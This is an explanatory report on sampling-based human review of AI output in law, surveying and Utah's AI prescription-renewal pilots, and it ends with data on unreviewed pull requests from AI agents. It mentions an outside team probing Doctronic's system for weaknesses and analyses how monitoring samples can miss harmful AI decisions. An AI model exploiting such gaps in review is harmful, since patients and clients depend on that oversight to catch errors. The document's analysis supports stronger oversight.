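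Prompts have added to an older argument about what lawyers can keep secret. US law generally protects "work product", the material lawyers prepare for a case, and a prompt may reveal which facts a lawyer thinks are important. Judges had already disagreed about whether the other side could see the training documents for older software. One gave full access, except to privileged documents, while another found no authority to order it. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to disclose the method, the sample and the results with their ranges, and to consider protecting their prompts. That advice suits a company selling the tools, but it is also workable. In the Rio Tinto case, Peck noted that an opponent could check a review without seeing the training documents, using estimated recall, samples of the discarded documents and gaps in the production. If the prompts stay secret, the other side needs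 to see the whole sample, including the documents that lawyers marked as irrelevant.

### Why a sample is enough here

Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable search, so a lawyer can comply without finding every document. The opponent is also entitled to a production that is reasonable as a whole, which a sample can measure directly. A missed email often does little harm because the same facts may appear in other emails or in testimony, whereas a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis has no such backup.

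The party that would suffer from a poor search is also in court, with lawyers and a strong motive to look for gaps. In a Tax Court case that Peck cites, the judge let a taxpayer use predictive software over the tax authority's objection, and noted that the authority could return to court if it had grounds to think the response incomplete. This protection is limited because an opponent can't easily notice that a document it has never seen is missing, so there is good reason to give the opponent a measured error rate, which it can use to argue for more searching.

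Privilege is the main exception. A party may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, even if they are relevant. Missing a relevant email mostly harms the other side, but handing over a privileged one harms the lawyer's own client, and the other side still knows what it said after returning it. Even if an estimated 99% of the production is free of privileged material, the client's most damaging memo could be in the remaining 1%.

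The workload is also manageable, because only documents that the party is about to hand over need this check. In the illustration above, reading the 25,000 documents found relevant takes about 420 hours at a minute each, compared with 15,000 hours for the 900,000 discards. If 500 of the 25,000 were privileged and software caught 95% of them, 25 would still reach the other side. Lawyers therefore often let software discard documents unread but read the ones they are about to produce.

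## Surveyors and lawyers, whose professional bodies accept sampled review of AI output

Courts can accept a sampled check of a document search partly because an opponent can challenge it. Someone who hires a surveyor, or a lawyer to review contracts, usually has no opponent checking the work, so the profession's rules matter more. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value, measure and inspect property around the world, has written sampled review of AI output into a binding rule.

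The rule is in section 4.2 of the RICS professional standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), in force since 9 March 2026. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects judges to do the same.

### A named surveyor for each output

The standard covers AI output with a "material impact" on a surveying service. Examples include a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault.

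By default, the surveyor or firm must decide whether each such output is reliable and keep a written record of the decision. The record covers any assumptions, each main concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare the record or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for the use of the output. If the output isn't good enough, the firm must tell the client in writing and give reasons.

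*Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, by Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, gives the example of an AI system summarising a lease. The system can do this quickly but miss how an unusual break clause, which lets a party end the lease early, affects the client. If a surveyor needs 15 minutes to compare each summary with its lease and write the record, 40 leases would take 10 hours, but 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, or about eight months of one person's time.

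### The exception for high volume

When a firm uses AI to automate a series of outputs or to produce them in large numbers, RICS considers it "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" to scrutinise and document each one. The firm must instead take "randomised dip samples" at regular intervals. A dip sample is a small number of items taken from the work for checking. Firms "remain accountable for each output", including those nobody checked.

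RICS left nearly everything else to the firm. The standard doesn't define a high volume or a regular interval, and it sets no sample size or error limit. It also doesn't specify whether the check must happen before the client receives the work, or what a firm must do after a bad sample. Under a literal reading, a firm that checked five summaries a year and found three of them wrong would have satisfied the sampling clause. Other parts of the standard would still require the firm to keep a risk register that covers erroneous outputs and to review it at least quarterly.

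The exception also makes it less clear who signs. By default, a named surveyor accepts responsibility, but the high-volume clause refers only to the accountability of firms. Sawhney and colleagues, who work for RICS, write that the surveyor remains accountable, but the clause doesn't require anyone to put their name to the unsampled outputs. Clients can also ask for written information about the firm's decisions on an output's reliability. If a firm has checked 50 of 5,000 summaries, it has made no such decision about the other 4,950 and can only report the results for the sample.

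### What RICS told its critics

RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), its response to the public consultation on the draft, helps explain why the clause has so little detail. Few of the 71 respondents could have had much experience of high-volume AI work. 36% said they did not yet use AI to provide surveying services, and 53% said they used only generic tools such as ChatGPT. About 61% thought the draft's expectations were realistic.

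One respondent doubted whether the rules on reliance and assurance were adequate for the potential scale of the task. RICS passed the comment to its expert working group, but its summary of the discussion contains no answer. The consultation draft already included the exception for high-volume work, as *AI-dentifying risks* (Cusack and Wherry, 2025) noted that July, and RICS kept it. The main change to section 4.2 was to add the named surveyor's sign-off, which RICS adapted from its rules on valuations.

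Respondents also wanted the reliability decision to include ranges of uncertainty. The working group refused because there was no stable consensus on what range was acceptable. The lack of consensus is a fair reason not to set one error limit for all surveying work, since a firm can tolerate more mistakes in summaries of planning history than in reports of structural cracks, but it is a weaker reason not to make each firm choose its own limit. The standard already requires firms to record their "risk appetite", the level of risk they will accept, so RICS could have asked them to express it as an error rate.

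The working group also rejected a proposal for compulsory audits by outside specialists, which it thought would be "too onerous and costly" and would put firms off using AI. It added that few such audits were available, and that firms could still commission one. So nobody outside the firm has to see its dip samples. In the US, by contrast, poultry plants with line-speed waivers send their test results to the regulator, and litigants often have to disclose theirs to the other side.

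Another suggestion was that a clear disclaimer should be enough when a firm shares AI-generated content. The group called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate", because firms owe human judgement to all their clients, not only to those who reject the disclaimer. That argument is hard to reconcile with the high-volume exception, under which a firm that checks 50 of 5,000 summaries applies no individual judgement to the other 99%. A better argument for treating the two differently is that a disclaimer tries to move the risk of an error to the client, whereas under the exception the firm still has to answer for it.

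### Ten to fifty items a quarter

Firms therefore have to design their own plans. Chronity's *Quarterly dip-sampling*, the documentation for compliance software, describes one. On the first day of each quarter, the software draws a random 10% of the previous period's routine AI-assisted work, with a minimum of 10 items and a maximum of 50. The pool excludes formal deliverables because each one needs its own reliability note.

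This table shows what a clean sample under that plan supports at 95% confidence:

| Routine outputs in the quarter | Items checked | Most defects that could remain | As a share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24% |
| 200 | 20 | 26 | 13% |
| 500 | 50 | 27 | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 289 | 5.8% |
| 50,000 | 50 | about 2,900 | 5.8% |

For a large lot, the upper bound on the error rate is about 26% after 10 clean items and 6% after 50. Ten items are close to useless as a measurement, because the sample would still be clean 35% of the time if one output in ten were wrong. The cap of 50 makes some sense, because the bound is nearly the same in the last three rows. But 50 is too few to claim an error rate under 1%, which takes 299 clean items. A busy firm could make that claim after six clean quarters, provided that neither the tool nor the work had changed in that time.

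Chronity tells reviewers that they are "not re-doing the work" but looking for obvious errors and checking that the item was routine. The second check is valuable, because the easiest way to abuse the exception is to file a formal report as routine work. But a reviewer who reads the summary and not the lease can't notice a missing break clause. A quarter in which reviewers found no errors would then support a bound of 6% only for errors visible in the summary. Chronity also says a recorded clean sample is exactly what an auditor wants to see. That may be true of an auditor who asks whether the firm did its checks, but a client would care more about which errors the checks could have caught.

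Suppose instead that the reviewer finds 2 defective summaries in a sample of 50 from a quarter's 5,000. The best estimate is 200 defective summaries, and the upper bound is about 12%, or 600. The firm can correct the two it found, but it remains accountable for the rest without knowing which they are. Rechecking every summary of the same kind would be sensible, though section 4.2 does not require it. With a quarterly review, the oldest summaries are three months old by then, and some clients will have signed their leases.

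RICS may yet fill in some of this. Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, quotes Pullinger as saying that RICS will review the standard at regular intervals.

### The ABA's smaller subset of contracts

In the US, each state sets binding rules for its own lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national voluntary body, publishes model rules and ethics opinions that states often follow. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task.

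One of its examples comes close to accepting sampled review. A lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

Lawyers following the ABA's approach validate a tool before relying on it, while surveyors following RICS's approach measure a tool already in use, so only the surveyors would notice if an update made it worse. A careful firm would do both checks, though neither body requires both.

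The ABA doesn't say how large the subset should be or ask for it to be random. Suppose a lawyer reviewing 1,000 contracts in a company takeover reads a random 30 of them and finds all 30 summaries accurate. The upper bound on the error rate is still about 9%, or about 90 inaccurate summaries, and one of them could be for the contract that lets the company's biggest customer leave after a change of owner.

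The opinion is even less strict about experience. It says a tool designed for legal work, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past use of it gives a reasonable basis to rely on the results. Mississippi's Opinion 267 repeats this passage word for word, and a critic writing in National Law Review objects to a state bar treating trust as the default for a technology whose main professional risk is plausible falsehood. The criticism is fair. A lawyer's experience with a tool is a kind of sample, but the lawyer didn't choose the cases at random and probably remembers only the errors that came to light. A lawyer who had counted the errors in 300 past uses would have a much better basis for trust than one who hadn't noticed any problems.

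The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* cites Opinion 512 for a different point, that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

### California's retreat from "any output"

California's bar began by proposing something close to item-by-item review. In March 2026 its ethics committee proposed a comment on the duty of competence that would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use in representing a client (LawNext, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). Under that wording, the lawyer in the ABA's example would have had to check every summary.

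*California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, published in the Daily Journal, argues that the draft rules, read strictly, would be hard to satisfy without giving up the efficiency of AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. An agent that reads 200 files and writes a chronology produces a lot of intermediate work, and the draft rules don't specify whether each piece counts as an output.

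The committee rewrote the comment after the first round of public responses. The version it approved in June, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires lawyers to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of their use of AI, including inputs and outputs. The word "verify" now applies to legal authorities. A lawyer must check that each one exists and is accurate before citing it to a client, another party or a court.

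It makes sense for lawyers to keep checking every case cited in a brief. There are perhaps a few dozen, each takes minutes to look up, and a single invented case can bring sanctions. Sawhney and colleagues mention a public database that had recorded more than 1,300 incidents of AI-fabricated material worldwide by early 2026, mostly in court filings.

For everything else, the June draft seems to leave room for sampling, though it doesn't mention sampling. Comments closed on 6 August 2026, and any change would need the California Supreme Court's approval. The guidance that the bar's trustees approved in May leaves less room for it. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) states that lawyers remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and that more autonomous systems need more oversight.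 It is unclear whether a California lawyer could rely on the ABA's example.

### A law firm that charges £7.50 a letter

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England, has dealt with the question of sampled review one firm at a time. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to offer legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim.

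Those prices leave very little time for review. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, £7.50 pays for two and a quarter minutes and £2 pays for 36 seconds, with nothing left for other costs.

At launch the founder, Philip Young, a commercial litigator, checked every document himself, which the Law Gazette noted wouldn't be viable if the service became popular. Young told Legal Futures that he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the system. The SRA had looked at the firm for eight months and obtained assurances about quality checks and closer oversight of early claims. It also barred the system from proposing case law, because AI systems are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

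Garfield's sequence is better than the one RICS allows. A surveying firm may start sampling on the first day it uses a tool for high-volume work, whereas Young reads everything until he has a record to rely on, much as inspectors do under Dodge's plan for continuous production. But the SRA's announcement gives no sample size, error limit or test for when full review can end. *AI Growth Lab case studies*, a UK government document, says the regulator agreed monitoring arrangements with the firm but gives no figures.

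Clients also approve each step before Garfield takes it, so a person reads every letter before it goes out. Clients can spot a wrong invoice number or a payment missing from the letter, but few plumbers or shopkeepers would notice that the legal deadline for suing had passed, so the solicitors' sample has to concentrate on legal errors.

### Architects, engineers and planning evidence

US bodies for architects and engineers neither permit sampling outright nor forbid it. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) compares guidance from four of them and finds that all require qualified human review "appropriate to the work", but that no single method is binding. An architect who seals a drawing personally attests to responsible control over it, so checking only a sample of drawings before sealing them all would be hard to defend. Sampling is easier to justify when AI helps screen suppliers' submissions,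 though the architect may still have to explain the choice if something fails. Insurers may settle the details before the professional bodies do, since they already look at how design firms use AI and may ask for evidence of how a firm checks it.

The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, relies on disclosure. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) describes its September 2026 guidance, which requires parties who use AI in their evidence to state what they used it for and what checks they made, and to take responsibility for accuracy. A party could presumably declare that it had checked a sample. When a local authority uses AI to summarise the public's responses to a planning application, it must also supply the originals. If the summary omits a resident's objection to a new road, the resident or the inspector can find it in the original letter.

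## How Utah's prescribing pilots move from full review to a monthly sample

Utah has published contracts that set out the steps from full review to sampling. Under the first contract, the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians check every renewal at first and eventually check only 5–10% of them each month. By comparison, RICS lets each surveying firm decide how much AI output to check, and England's solicitors' regulator has not published figures for the one AI law firm it authorised.

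### Setting a licensing rule aside

Utah reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians, so an AI system that authorises one breaks the licensing rules. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's commerce department and gave it the power to relax such rules for limited trials, a process Utah law calls regulatory mitigation. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a rule only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

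A first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement relaxes only the state rules it names, so federal law still applies and an injured patient can still sue. The earliest trials covered uses other than prescribing, and JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions one for a mental health app that schools could offer to teenagers and another for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

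The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but it carries electronic signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows the AI to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, and the licensing division promises not to treat this as unlawful conduct. The division also relaxes several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.

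A further waiver protects physicians from discipline by the division merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Every renewal still carries a licensed physician's name. The office says the physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so in the later phases a named physician signs off on renewals that nobody has read. The office also says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the waiver in Doctronic's contract. Civil liability remains, and companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

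### How a renewal works

A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about any side effects, new illnesses, new allergies or new medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also request a physician.

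The system can renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that patients pay $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 buys just over a minute and a half of review, so the company has a strong financial reason to reach the sampling phase.

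Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders were among the researchers. The study also tested a different task, because urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, while a renewal requires deciding whether a drug the patient already takes is still right for them.

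### 250 patients, 1,000 patients, then a sample

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts gave different numbers. Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI would handle that class alone. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, also gave 250 per class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Neither account mentions the 1,000 patients in phase two.

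The office says in its FAQ that it has changed the condition for leaving phase one, which now matches what the press reported about the medication classes. Each group of medications advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ doesn't date the change, and the signed agreement still has the original figure. The agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing.

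The amendment is an improvement because it requires 250 reviews for each drug group. If blood thinners make up 4% of requests, the first 250 patients overall would include only about ten people on blood thinners, and ten renewals without a harmful error are compatible with a harmful error rate of up to 26% in that group. If physicians review 250 blood thinner renewals and find no harmful errors, the upper bound falls to 1.2%. This requires more review. The formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if the groups follow those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group leaves phase one.

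The agreement describes phase three only as a "structured sampling approach" and does not require random selection. The state's commerce department has since told the licensing board that the sampling will be random.

### What the first reviewers found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

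| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Ask a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Ask a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The 65 cases in the second row are the worrying ones. In phase one, a physician can ask for the missing test before the pharmacy gets the renewal. In phase two, the physician would ask after the pharmacy had it, and in phase three nobody would ask in 90–95% of such cases.

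Most of these 65 are probably harmless. About three months into the trial, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements using a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that these posed little danger to typical users.

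TechTarget's account doesn't include the number of cases behind the 91%. If the figure came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

The reviewers also seem to have been Doctronic's own. The agreement doesn't require independent reviewers, and it asks the company to report observations by its "in-house licensed physicians", who have no obvious reason to be harsh on their employer's product. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, the office reported that an independent evaluation had begun and that a third party would validate the company's data. The published percentages shouldn't be read as the result of that evaluation.

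### How rare an error the phases can detect

If phase one ends with 250 reviewed renewals and no harmful errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful errors will be about 1.2%. If Doctronic then renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, up to 24 harmful renewals a month would be consistent with that record. Another 1,000 clean renewals in phase two would lower the bound to 0.24%, or about five a month. Even that record would be compatible with a harmful error in one of every 420 renewals, although Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

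Both bounds also assume that the system stays the same, but the agreement provides for regular updates and for further training the AI on clinical outcomes.

In phase three, physicians would read 100 to 200 of the 2,000 renewals each month. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, or two a month. The table shows how likely the sample is to include any of them:

| | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
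| Renewals reviewed each month | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of including at least one harmful renewal in a month | 10% | 19% |
| Chance of including at least one in a year | 71% | 92% |
| Harmful renewals outside the sample in a year, out of 24 | about 23 | about 22 |

At this error rate, a 10% sample would typically take about five months to include its first harmful renewal, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Also, if physicians review the sample at the end of the month, a patient who received a 30-day supply on the first day will already have taken nearly all of it.

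The sample is much more likely to reveal a large deterioration. If an update raised the harmful error rate tenfold, to 1%, a 10% sample would include at least one harmful renewal in the first month 88% of the time, and a 5% sample 64% of the time. But a single harmful renewal would be hard to interpret, because a 10% sample would also include one in about a fifth of months at the old error rate. The agreement sets no acceptance number, which is the limit on how many harmful renewals a sample may contain.

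A fixed 5–10% sample yields few reviews when volume is low. A newly released group of drugs with 200 renewals a month would get only 10 to 20 reviews, and even 20 reviews with no errors would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate.

### Does agreeing with a physician mean the renewal was safe?

All these calculations assume that a reviewer can recognise a harmful renewal. In phase one, the reviewing physician judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient, deliberately or not, leaves out that she is pregnant or that a specialist told her last month to stop the drug, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the pilot would count that as agreement. The licensing board's chair, Alan Smith, raised this problem at a meeting in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

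The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses the information missing from Surescripts, which mostly shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled. A full medical record can show falling kidney function, a new diagnosis or a bad reaction to a single dose. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment before renewing anything. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the rule could have excluded the people most likely to benefit. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or take an appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

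The office reasoned in part that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum undercuts this argument by proposing to require recent laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. For these drugs, the office was in effect asking for more individual checking, because reviewing a sample of AI decisions can't reveal information that was missing from all of them.

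The office makes a stronger argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice, where a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Researchers have linked people not taking their medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. An AI that made slightly more mistakes than physicians could still do more good than harm if it kept enough patients on the right drugs. I think this is the right comparison, as it was for the machine that cleared Pap smears, but the office doesn't yet have the evidence to make it. It said in its status report that it had no robust data on benefits.

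The office also conceded that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency physician with little medical history to go on can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A missing record matters most in long-term illness, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

According to the slides for the licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This is reassuring if careful physicians rarely disagree about a renewal, but if they often disagree, it shows only that the AI is about as inconsistent as they are. The pilot agreement also doesn't require physicians to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they may sometimes have deferred to it.

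Doctronic would need to follow up with patients to find out whether renewals were safe. It must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who starts bleeding on apixaban will go to an emergency department, where staff have no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The company could call a random sample of patients after a month and ask whether they had been to hospital or whether another clinician had changed the drug. Comparing their answers with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way would be better. Either approach would measure harm more directly than a second opinion on the same form.

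### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned about the Doctronic pilot after it had started. In a letter to the office on 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one, and that patients who refill without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

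The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the office and the licensing division wrote that the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician reviewing every renewal, and was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to examine the data but reminded it that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they complained that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

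This was a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, since a physician still reviewed each refill before it went to the pharmacy. It didn't address the board's main argument, which concerns the later phases, when that advance review ends. If every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, no agreement rate from phase one could justify those phases. The poultry inspectors' union won its first case on similar reasoning, but Congress had required by law that each bird be inspected, whereas the Utah legislature has allowed the office to set the licensing rules aside. The board therefore can't claim a legal right to have every refill reassessed, and has to persuade the office before any group of drugs moves to phase two.

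Other groups sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), the consumer group that had criticised the redesigned poultry inspections, wrote in May to support a suspension. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had already warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the board's June meeting that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had written none for AI working alone. The Utah Medical Association's representative said that AI should not replace care. Board member James Sutton thought the discussion had started from how to do this rather than whether to.

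Academic critics focused on accountability. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if its errors injured patients, TechTarget reported. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The state has since listed Mello as an outside adviser. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called for a licensing system for AI.

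The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The office also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's formulary.

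The board ratified its letter unanimously in May, though its two public members explained why they hadn't signed it. It then set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss new proposals. The pilots have continued. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

### Legion's pass marks and Nolla's acne prescriptions

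A second company, Legion Health, has a contract to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Its phases are the same size as Doctronic's original ones, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also set numerical pass marks. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine) before the company moves to a monthly random sample. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement with the AI among its benchmarks but gives no figure. At 91%, Doctronic would have had about 22 disagreements in 250 recommendations and would have failed Legion's test.

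In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. August AI will renew existing prescriptions under the general rules for refill pilots. Expect Fitness will assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the company's product as care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its AI will diagnose acne and write the first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

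All three pilots start under full human review. Doctronic was still at that stage in the five-month results, when every recommended renewal went to a physician.

Nolla's AI may prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, rules the office calls hard stops. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. The company can apply to move to weekly review after the fact once physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time "across hundreds of cases" and the AI has missed no hard stops. In the long run, physicians will audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

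How much a 95% pass mark proves depends on how many cases the company counts. If physicians agree in 95 cases out of 100, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. With 475 out of 500, the range narrows to about 93% to 97%. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass:

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing on 100 cases | Chance of passing on 500 cases |
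|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 4% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |
| 97% | 92% | over 99% |

A system that physicians disagree with 7% of the time would pass a review of 100 cases more than a quarter of the time, but would almost always fail a review of 500. Requiring "hundreds" of cases is therefore useful, as long as the office holds companies to the upper end of that range.

The rule about hard stops is weaker than it looks because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If 10 of the first 300 patients were pregnant or had severe acne, and the AI caught all 10, the upper bound on the share of such patients it misses would still be 26%. Nolla could test the hard stops properly before launch by running several hundred invented patients with known reasons for refusal through the system.

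The office's policy is to require more evidence as the possible harm rises, and the pass marks of 95% for acne creams and 98% for antidepressants fit that policy. By the same policy, Doctronic, whose formulary includes blood thinners and heart drugs, should have a higher pass mark than Nolla.

### What happens after a bad month

Doctronic's signed agreement, like Dodge's plan for continuous production, requires full review until the company has built up a record. Dodge's plan also requires a return to full review after a defect, but the agreement has no such rule. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan isn't good enough. The office can also terminate the contract. But an official has to decide to use these powers, and may hesitate to take a step as drastic as ending the pilot over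 one poor sample.

The newer agreements with Nolla and Expect Fitness have an automatic rule for returning to full review. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops working alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. This depends on somebody noticing and reporting the event, and no result from the audits of 10% of prescriptions triggers the same change. The office requires immediate review of any reported adverse event or clinical disagreement, but this seems to cover only the case in question, not the unsampled prescriptions.

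The contract could easily include a rule that restores full review when physicians disagree with too many of the sampled prescriptions. Suppose they review 200 prescriptions a month and normally agree with 95%, disagreeing with about ten. The rule could restore full review whenever they disagreed with more than 16. If the agreement rate were still 95%, this would happen by chance in about one month out of 40. If the rate had fallen to 90%, full review would return after the first month about four times out of five.

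Utah brought in outside evaluators alongside the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), and two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Under the rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness, independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and test the systems' safeguards. If an auditor drew the monthly sample instead of receiving it from the company, that would also settle whether the sample is random.

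## What makes a sample of AI output good evidence

Utah's contracts set how many AI prescriptions physicians must check each month. What those checks prove depends on whether the physicians sample at random, whether they recognise the errors they see, and whether the system has stayed the same since the checks. All three conditions are hard to meet with AI output.

Software is a good example because AI agents now write whole changes to programs, and public code repositories record who reviewed them.

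### Code that nobody read

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind, and a person took part in reviewing about 16%.

The gap between agents and people disappears in projects where both submit work. In those projects, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's, and a person helped review about three in ten of each. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test. The counts include pull requests that were never merged, and developers may have read some code without leaving a comment.

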